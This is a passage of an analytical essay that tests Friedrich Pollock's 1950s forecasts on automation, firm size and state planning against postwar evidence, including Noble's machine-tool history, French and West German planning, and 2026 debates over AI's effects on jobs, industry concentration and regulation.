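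Carlsson thought that factory automation had the opposite effect. The machines Pollock saw in car plants made large numbers of identical parts, but computer-controlled machine tools can switch between products, which makes small batches cheaper. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, compared seven American metal industries to test the effect of these tools. Some industries relied on types of tools that manufacturers computerized early, such as lathes, and others on types computerized later. They found no effect on plant size. This result counts against Carlsson's explanation and doesn't support Pollock's forecast either, though it doesn't show whether firms that own several plants grew or shrank.

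Carlsson's other explanation was that companies were selling off businesses they had bought in the merger boom of the 1960s and early 1970s. He cites David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer, who estimated that buyers had resold a third of the acquired units by 1981. Many of those mergers joined unrelated businesses and had little to do with sharing the cost of a machine.

Competition policy does not explain the American trend well. Concentration in manufacturing rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, when American authorities were strict about mergers between competitors, and concentration in services kept rising after they became more lenient in the 1980s. Policy probably mattered more for cartels. Pollock expected them to multiply, but West Germany banned most of them from 1958.

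Foreign trade makes it harder to infer power from size. A company can produce a growing share of the cars made in America and still lose customers to imported Toyotas. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power and found no long-run rise in profits as a share of sales. Pollock was right that large firms would own more of the economy, but the data do not show that these firms gained power over their customers.

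### Who controlled the machine tools

Pollock also expected automation to strengthen managers inside the firm. The historian David Noble studied this in the American machine-tool industry. His *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) describes two ways of making a machine tool cut metal automatically.

Engineers at General Electric demonstrated the first, called record-playback, in 1947. A skilled machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made copies accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the second, numerical control, under a contract with the US Air Force. A programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape. General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted an order for numerical control equipment worth several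 million dollars.

The company had technical reasons for the choice. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that nobody could cut by hand, and record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist had already done. Machine-tool builders who saw demonstrations complained that it was not accurate enough. But the company had also lost a bitter strike in 1946, and its engineers told Noble that managers disliked depending on machinists to make the tapes. One engineer, Earl Troup, said that numerical control shifted control to management and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Noble concludes that the managers' wish for control mattered more than the technical problems, many of which further work might have solved.

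Managers at the company's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, found control harder to get than they had hoped. They expected unskilled people to press the buttons, so they put the jobs in a lower pay grade. The operators argued that the work took as much skill as before. Castings varied, tools wore down, and more than nine in ten new programs contained errors, so somebody had to watch the cut and adjust it. In January 1965 the whole plant went on strike over the pay grade, and the operators won after 28 days.

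Operators could also control the pace, because each machine had overrides that changed the speed set by the tape. They needed the overrides to make good parts, but also used them to slow down. An engineer drew up a plan to lock the overrides, but the company never carried it out. By the late 1960s the area with the most advanced machines had the plant's highest scrap rate and lowest productivity.

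In 1968 managers gave some of the control back through the Pilot Program, in which 21 operators ran seven machines without a foreman, corrected their programs, helped schedule the work and received a 10% bonus. The union wanted to extend the scheme, but the company ended it in 1975 and brought back foremen, and production problems returned. Noble argues that the managers preferred power to profit. He believes the scheme paid for itself, but a manager at the plant wrote that it had failed, so the case is stronger evidence about the limits of managers' control than about profit.

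The main objection to Noble is that he generalizes from giant military contractors. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die technology company in Michigan, wrote to The New York Review of Books in 1984 that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. In these shops, an experienced machinist usually both planned and ran the job. Kuttner claimed that such shops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, though he too thought Noble had overstated the loss of skill.

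Later research supports Kuttner's broader point. Boustan and colleagues describe how Japanese makers developed cheaper machines for small and medium-sized firms in the 1960s. *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (Keefe, 1991) examined 57 machining jobs and found that thirty years of numerical control had lowered average skill by 1% or not at all. An average can hide workshops where programmers took over the interesting work, and skilled workers can still have little say. But the technology clearly did not require the arrangement at Lynn. Pollock was right that it gave managers a new way to control workers, but he underestimated how much managers would still need them.

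The early machines also fit poorly with Pollock's condition that automation be left to the market. The Air Force paid for their development, and Japan's trade ministry supported the cheaper versions.

### Planning in West Germany and France

West Germany moved towards planning in 1967, during its first postwar recession. Output fell slightly that year and unemployment reached about 2%. The Stability and Growth Act, which the economics minister Karl Schiller championed, committed the federal and state governments to stable prices, high employment, balanced foreign trade and steady growth. Under the Act, the government could raise or lower income tax by up to 10% for a year, and save revenue in a boom to spend in a slump, but firms still decided what to produce. Ministers also met unions and employers to discuss wages, in talks known as Concerted Action.

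The Act seemed to work at first. The government launched two spending programmes in 1967, and the economy grew by more than 5% in 1968 and more than 7% in 1969, while unemployment fell below 1%. The Act was only partly responsible, because lower interest rates and booming exports also contributed. The oil crisis of 1973 then brought inflation and unemployment at the same time. Higher spending would have worsened inflation, while lower spending would have worsened unemployment, and the independent central bank gave priority to reducing inflation. The unions left Concerted Action in 1977 after employers challenged a worker-representation law in the constitutional court. The Act is still in force, but it no longer guides policy as Schiller intended.

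French planning went further into particular industries. The planning commission, founded in 1946 under Jean Monnet, first concentrated on coal, electricity, steel, cement, transport and farm machinery. Officials, employers and some trade unionists agreed on targets in joint committees. Economists call this indicative planning because the targets did not bind private firms. The state could still steer firms with cheap credit, tax breaks and orders from public companies. In theory, a steelmaker that knew how many cars and bridges others meant to build could invest with less risk.

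The early plans helped France rebuild, and the economy grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. West Germany and Italy grew slightly faster without an equivalent system, so planning cannot have been essential to growth. Planning became harder as France opened its borders to trade, because the commission could not set targets for foreign competitors. The commission used a large computer model of the economy for the plan of 1971–75, but the oil crisis upset the forecasts. Pollock had thought that the computer removed the main obstacle to planning, but it did not enable the French planners to predict the price of oil.

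François Mitterrand's government increased state direction of the economy in 1981. It nationalized major industrial groups and most large banks, and raised public spending. Much of the extra spending went on imports, the franc lost value, and in 1983 the government turned to austerity. France adopted no national plan after the one that ended in 1992, and it abolished the planning commission in 2006.

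The steel industry came closest to fitting Pollock's argument that overcapacity forces governments to plan. After demand collapsed in the 1970s, European mills could make far more steel than buyers wanted. In 1980 the European Community imposed compulsory production quotas, the last of which it lifted in 1988. The quotas did not lead to planning of the wider economy. In the United States, where most of Pollock's evidence came from, Leontief backed a bill for a national planning board in 1975, but Congress never passed it.

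### Did policy save the forecast on jobs?

Pollock's defenders can still argue that postwar governments prevented the unemployment he predicted. They supported demand, hired more people themselves and, especially in West Germany, oversaw a fall in working hours. If automation was never left to the market, low unemployment does not refute a forecast of what would happen if it were. Pollock's 1964 concession to compensation theory supports this reading, since it assumed such policies.

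This defence should not be used to excuse every result. If policy was holding back technological unemployment, withdrawing that policy should raise unemployment most where output per worker is growing fastest, and people displaced there should struggle to find work even when other employers are short of staff. If the forecast failed, unemployment should mainly follow total spending, and private employers should rehire people once spending recovers.

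The evidence mostly suggests that the forecast simply failed. Unemployment rose in Western Europe after 1973 while productivity growth was slowing, but an automation crisis would have come with faster productivity growth. In America the government's share of non-farm jobs fell from about 19% in 1975 to 16% in 2000, and working hours fell only slowly, yet unemployment in 2000 was low. Boustan and colleagues found that industries more exposed to computerized tools lost production workers but gained employees overall. That result is not fully independent of government, because aircraft makers were among the most exposed and depended heavily on public contracts.

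No rich country gave up demand management, so none of this shows how an economy would perform without it. Even governments that praised the free market ran deficits in recessions, and central banks cut interest rates. The defence therefore does not explain public hiring and shorter hours in America well, and its account of demand remains untested.

It is also a problem for the fourth forecast. If tax cuts, public spending and lower interest rates were enough to prevent mass unemployment, governments did not need the planned economy that Pollock called the only rational answer. His defenders could count these policies as planning, but by that definition almost every modern government plans, and the forecast rules out very little.

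Mattick (1969), in *The Limits of the Mixed Economy*, also expected that the market and planning could not stay mixed, because one must come to dominate the other. So far the mixture has lasted. French public spending rose from about 35% of national output in 1960 to about half in 1990, even as the planning commission lost influence. Governments spent a larger share of national income without taking over most investment decisions, which is closer to Neumann's picture of private capital than to Pollock's state capitalism.

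The third forecast was largely right about the size of firms, at least in America, and the kind of fixed costs Pollock described probably helped them grow. It is less convincing about their power, because large firms still faced foreign competitors and their managers still depended on skilled workers. The fourth forecast was wrong about central planning. Governments did intervene more, as he expected, but they moved away from planning when the economy became less stable in the 1970s.

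## How later writers and AI debates have used the study

Later writers have drawn on two works by Pollock, his 1941 theory of state capitalism and his 1956 study of automation, and often treat them as one. In the 1941 theory, Pollock assumes that the market has lost its leading role, while in the 1956 study he examines what will happen if firms keep deciding for themselves which machines to buy. Using the 1941 theory to explain the power of technology companies therefore does not test his forecasts about automation.

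The automation book suddenly made Pollock internationally famous, writes Emery in *Friedrich Pollock e l'era dell'automazione* (2024), relying on Lenhard's biography. But in 2014 The Charnel-House called the book virtually forgotten in the history of economic literature, and Frey's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia?* (2024), still described Pollock's work as having "largely fallen into oblivion". Interest has grown since Lenhard's biography came out in German in 2019 and in English in 2024, but mainly among philosophers and social theorists.

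### Panzieri and Mandel

Raniero Panzieri, a dissident Italian socialist, helped found the journal *Quaderni Rossi* in Turin in 1961 and published *The capitalist use of machinery* (2017, first published in 1961) in its first issue. He argued that employers' need for control had shaped machines and working methods from the start. Many Italian trade unionists then believed instead that new technology was rational in itself and that employers merely misused it. According to Panzieri, managers planned production in order to command workers, and large firms were extending this planning from the factory to the market, so an economy could be planned and still be capitalist.

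This sounds like Pollock, whose book had been available in Italian since 1956, but Panzieri does not mention him in the essay or in the notes to the online English edition, which is missing one note. Panzieri cites Marx, Lenin, Italian trade-union debates and the American economist Paul Sweezy. He also accuses Georges Friedmann, who wrote the preface to the French edition of Pollock's book, of distorting Marx.

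The two men also expected workers to rebel for different reasons. Pollock thought they would refuse to endure years of unemployment. Panzieri thought they would rebel even while their wages rose, because each advance in technology made them more dependent on the employer. He expected the revolt to begin in the most modern factories. Both were sceptical about leisure. Emery quotes a prediction from Pollock's revised edition that a four-day week would give workers one more day to waste on television westerns. Panzieri thought free time would liberate nobody until workers controlled production.

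Panzieri's circle came closer to Pollock's 1941 theory in later issues of the journal. *Panzieri a Francoforte. E poi subito a Torino* (Cerotto, 2021) compares that theory with a 1963 article in the journal that described Fiat, Italy's state companies and the government as merging private and public management into a single plan. Pollock had argued that nineteenth-century free enterprise could no more return than feudalism could in France after Napoleon. But Panzieri did not accept that planning had pacified the workers, and he wanted researchers to go into the factories to check.

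Giacomo Marramao, who edited an Italian collection of Pollock's writings from 1928 to 1941, made a similar comparison. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Krahl Panzieri and Technological Capitalism* (2018), he argued that Panzieri and the German student leader Hans-Jürgen Krahl shared Pollock's assumption that capitalism could permanently leave its competitive phase. These resemblances to the 1941 theory do not show that Panzieri used the automation study.

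In *Late Capitalism* (1972), the Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel also regarded automation as a new technological revolution that would destabilize capitalism, but for a different reason than Pollock. Pollock feared that displaced workers would stop buying, while Mandel followed Marx in holding that profit ultimately comes from human labour. On this view, a firm can earn more by automating before its rivals, but if every firm automated completely, there would be no profit left to share. Mandel therefore thought capitalism could not survive full automation, and he rejected Pollock's 1941 suggestion that state intervention could abolish its crises. Mandel's conclusion depends on a theory of value that most economists reject, whereas Pollock's worry about lost purchasing power does not.

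### The recent revival

Emery, whose 2023 Jacobin essay called Pollock's work on automation especially timely, reads the 1941 theory and the automation book as a single argument. In 1941 Pollock had compared the state-capitalist economy to one giant steel, chemical or car company. By the 1960s, in Emery's reading, automation had made it possible to manage people's leisure and votes as well as their work. One of his examples is an American proposal to use the hours that automation saved for compulsory retraining. Workers who refused would have to keep their old hours or lose pay. Emery also quotes a 1957 letter in which Pollock told Felix Weil, the Institute's founding patron, that the technocrats were on the march all over the world.

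Emery portrays Pollock as more pessimistic than he appears at the end of the book. Emery concludes that Critical Theory, the Frankfurt School's social philosophy, could find refuge only in small circles of clear-sighted people. But he also notes that Pollock's revised edition quotes an October 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, the leader of the British Labour Party, said that technical progress could serve everyone only as part of a national plan. Pollock would have had little reason to quote Wilson if he had given up on politics.

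Frey takes up this more practical side. He draws his definition of automation not from the book but from a lecture Pollock gave in Munich, published in 1956. Pollock offered three definitions there, and Frey chooses the one in which machines replace labour that only people could do before. It is broad enough to cover AI, but Frey admits that it leaves awkward cases, such as the self-service till, which removes the cashier's job by handing the work to the customer.

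Frey adopts Pollock's complaint, from the 1964 edition, about economists who appeal to the long run. He also agrees that social conditions decide what automation does to people, but he does not treat mass unemployment as automation's normal result. German output per person grew about twelvefold between 1850 and 2000, and in 2018 a record 75.9% of Germans aged 15 to 65 had jobs. But annual working hours per head of population had fallen from about 1,500 under the German Empire to fewer than 700 around 2000. Frey therefore recommends a shorter working week, along with carbon taxes, a basic income and more democratic control of investment. He also argues that enough growth to re-employ everybody might do unacceptable damage to the environment, an objection that postwar optimists rarely faced.

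The historian Martina Heßler has found that the same arguments recur in each automation debate. Optimists can take this as a sign that people raise the alarm out of habit. Frey replies that even if labour markets recovered after three industrial revolutions, three cases are too few to guarantee a fourth recovery. Heßler's finding is a good reason to distrust claims that a debate is new, but it doesn't show whether the latest machines will displace more people than the last ones did.

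The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2024), in *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen*, sorts explanations of why automation develops as it does into three groups. Value theories, among which he counts those of Mandel and Benanav, explain it by the search for profit. Labour-process theories explain it by the way employers divide up work, since a task that managers have broken into simple steps is easier to hand to a machine. Standpoint theories explain it by social conflict, as Panzieri did. Pasquinelli places Pollock's book in the labour-process group, next to the American Marxist Harry Braverman, because Pollock drew attention to information technology on the assembly line.

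Pollock fits this scheme awkwardly. In his lecture *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) adds a fourth group for theories of automation as measurement. He insists that a theory of automation is not a study of technology's impact on society, but Pollock's book is largely a study of impact. In a footnote, Pasquinelli credits Pollock with distinguishing automation from mechanization by the growing role of information in control, but treats the two terms as equivalent for his own purposes. He keeps Pollock's interest in information and drops the claim that automation was a break with the past.

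The most direct application to today's technology companies uses Pollock's 1941 theory. Jackson (2026), in *Neumann v. Pollock v. Big Tech's Fabulist Capitalism*, revisits Pollock's dispute with Neumann and judges that Neumann had the better argument, since capitalism and its crises have survived. But Jackson thinks Pollock may have been right that the largest firms can escape market discipline. Pollock expected their managers to rule by scientific calculation, whereas Jackson suggests that technology billionaires raise money through extravagant promises and populist politics, so corporate and state power might remain separate. Jackson presents much of this as "what if" questions, and high share prices alone cannot show that a company no longer has to compete for customers.

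### AI and jobs in 2026

If Pollock's jobs forecast applied to AI, AI should be raising unemployment. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

A gap of this kind does not show how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people. The gap is 19% if one group shrinks to 81 while the other stays at 100, but it is also about 19% if one stays at 100 while the other grows to 123, even though neither group has lost jobs in the second case.

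*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) compared hiring in French occupations with different exposure to AI. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the exposed occupations, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. German factories had responded to robots in much the same way.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. The same cause could explain part of the decline in other countries if exposed employers happened to be more sensitive to it.

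None of these studies supports a forecast of mass unemployment so far. The American and French results are closer to Pollock's complaint about the long run, because stable total employment does little for a graduate who cannot find a first job. These results may also matter for his forecast on skills. Employers usually develop experienced staff by starting beginners on simpler work. If AI does that work instead, the group of workers who are hard to replace could shrink later, even though AI has not replaced its current members.

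### Who owns the models and the computers

Pollock's forecast about large firms fits AI better. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three in November 2026 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Much of the industry depends on chips from one supplier, Nvidia. The company's revenue reached $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

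The costs also resemble those Pollock described. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Commitments on this scale require very large sales, which makes it hard for a small firm to compete at the frontier. If several companies build for the same customers and demand falls short, the industry could have the overcapacity that worried Pollock.

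But companies with advanced models still face competition. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, partly because it had to rent expensive computing capacity from others. Customers can also choose cheaper models that they can download and run themselves, such as Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Concentration is high among companies developing the most advanced models, but these figures do not support the stronger claim that market competition no longer constrains them.

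### Amodei's proposals and Pollock's planning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed American laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators at the companies that build the most advanced models. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

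Amodei's measures would regulate a dangerous product, but Pollock meant something much wider by planning. Companies would still decide how much to invest, what to sell and how many people to employ. The power to block training comes closest to Pollock's idea, since it would let the government overrule an investment. But officials could use it only to stop a project, whereas Pollock's planners would also choose what to build and arrange work for displaced workers.

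Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can often afford inspections more easily than newcomers. However, the rules would apply first to Anthropic and its closest rivals, and a company's support for a law does not prove that the law serves only that company.

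Critics can also point to a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill required no licence for evaluators and let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws. If companies end up writing their own rules, Neumann's account, in which businessmen run the controls over business, will describe the result better than Pollock's state capitalism.

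### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The machines in Pollock's book were expensive, made standardized goods and did one job each, such as making engine blocks for a car company. One AI model can write software, draft contracts and help with research, and a small business can rent it only when it needs it. The high fixed costs therefore fall on the companies that build models and data centres. Pollock expected such costs to favour large firms among the users of automation. With AI, they may instead concentrate supply in a few companies, while renting may help small businesses compete.

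Renting could also make displacement faster, because a firm does not have to wait for its old machines to wear out. Suppose AI removes 2 million jobs and each displaced worker needs three years to find another. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, about 600,000 people are out of work at a time. If the losses all happen within two years, all 2 million are out of work at once. Pollock's argument about the transition would then matter more than it did for factory automation, though current figures show no such surge in job losses.

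AI also does some of the design work that Pollock at first reserved for people. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People still had to help with or redo more than half, so this is not yet automation in Pollock's full sense. But compensation theory assumes that people will fill the new jobs. If machines learn new kinds of work as quickly as people do, Leontief's comparison with horses becomes harder to dismiss.

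A defender of Pollock can reply that his main question was who controls the machines and for whose benefit, not how they are designed. That question applies to a rented AI model as much as to an automatic engine line. Frey makes a similar case when he argues that the danger in automation comes from people's dependence on wages. The reply is persuasive about power, because a business that rents AI depends on a supplier that can raise the price or withdraw the model, whereas a factory owner in the 1950s at least owned the automatic line. It gives much less support to the jobs forecast, because knowing who controls a machine is not enough to predict how many workers it will replace or how soon they will find other work.
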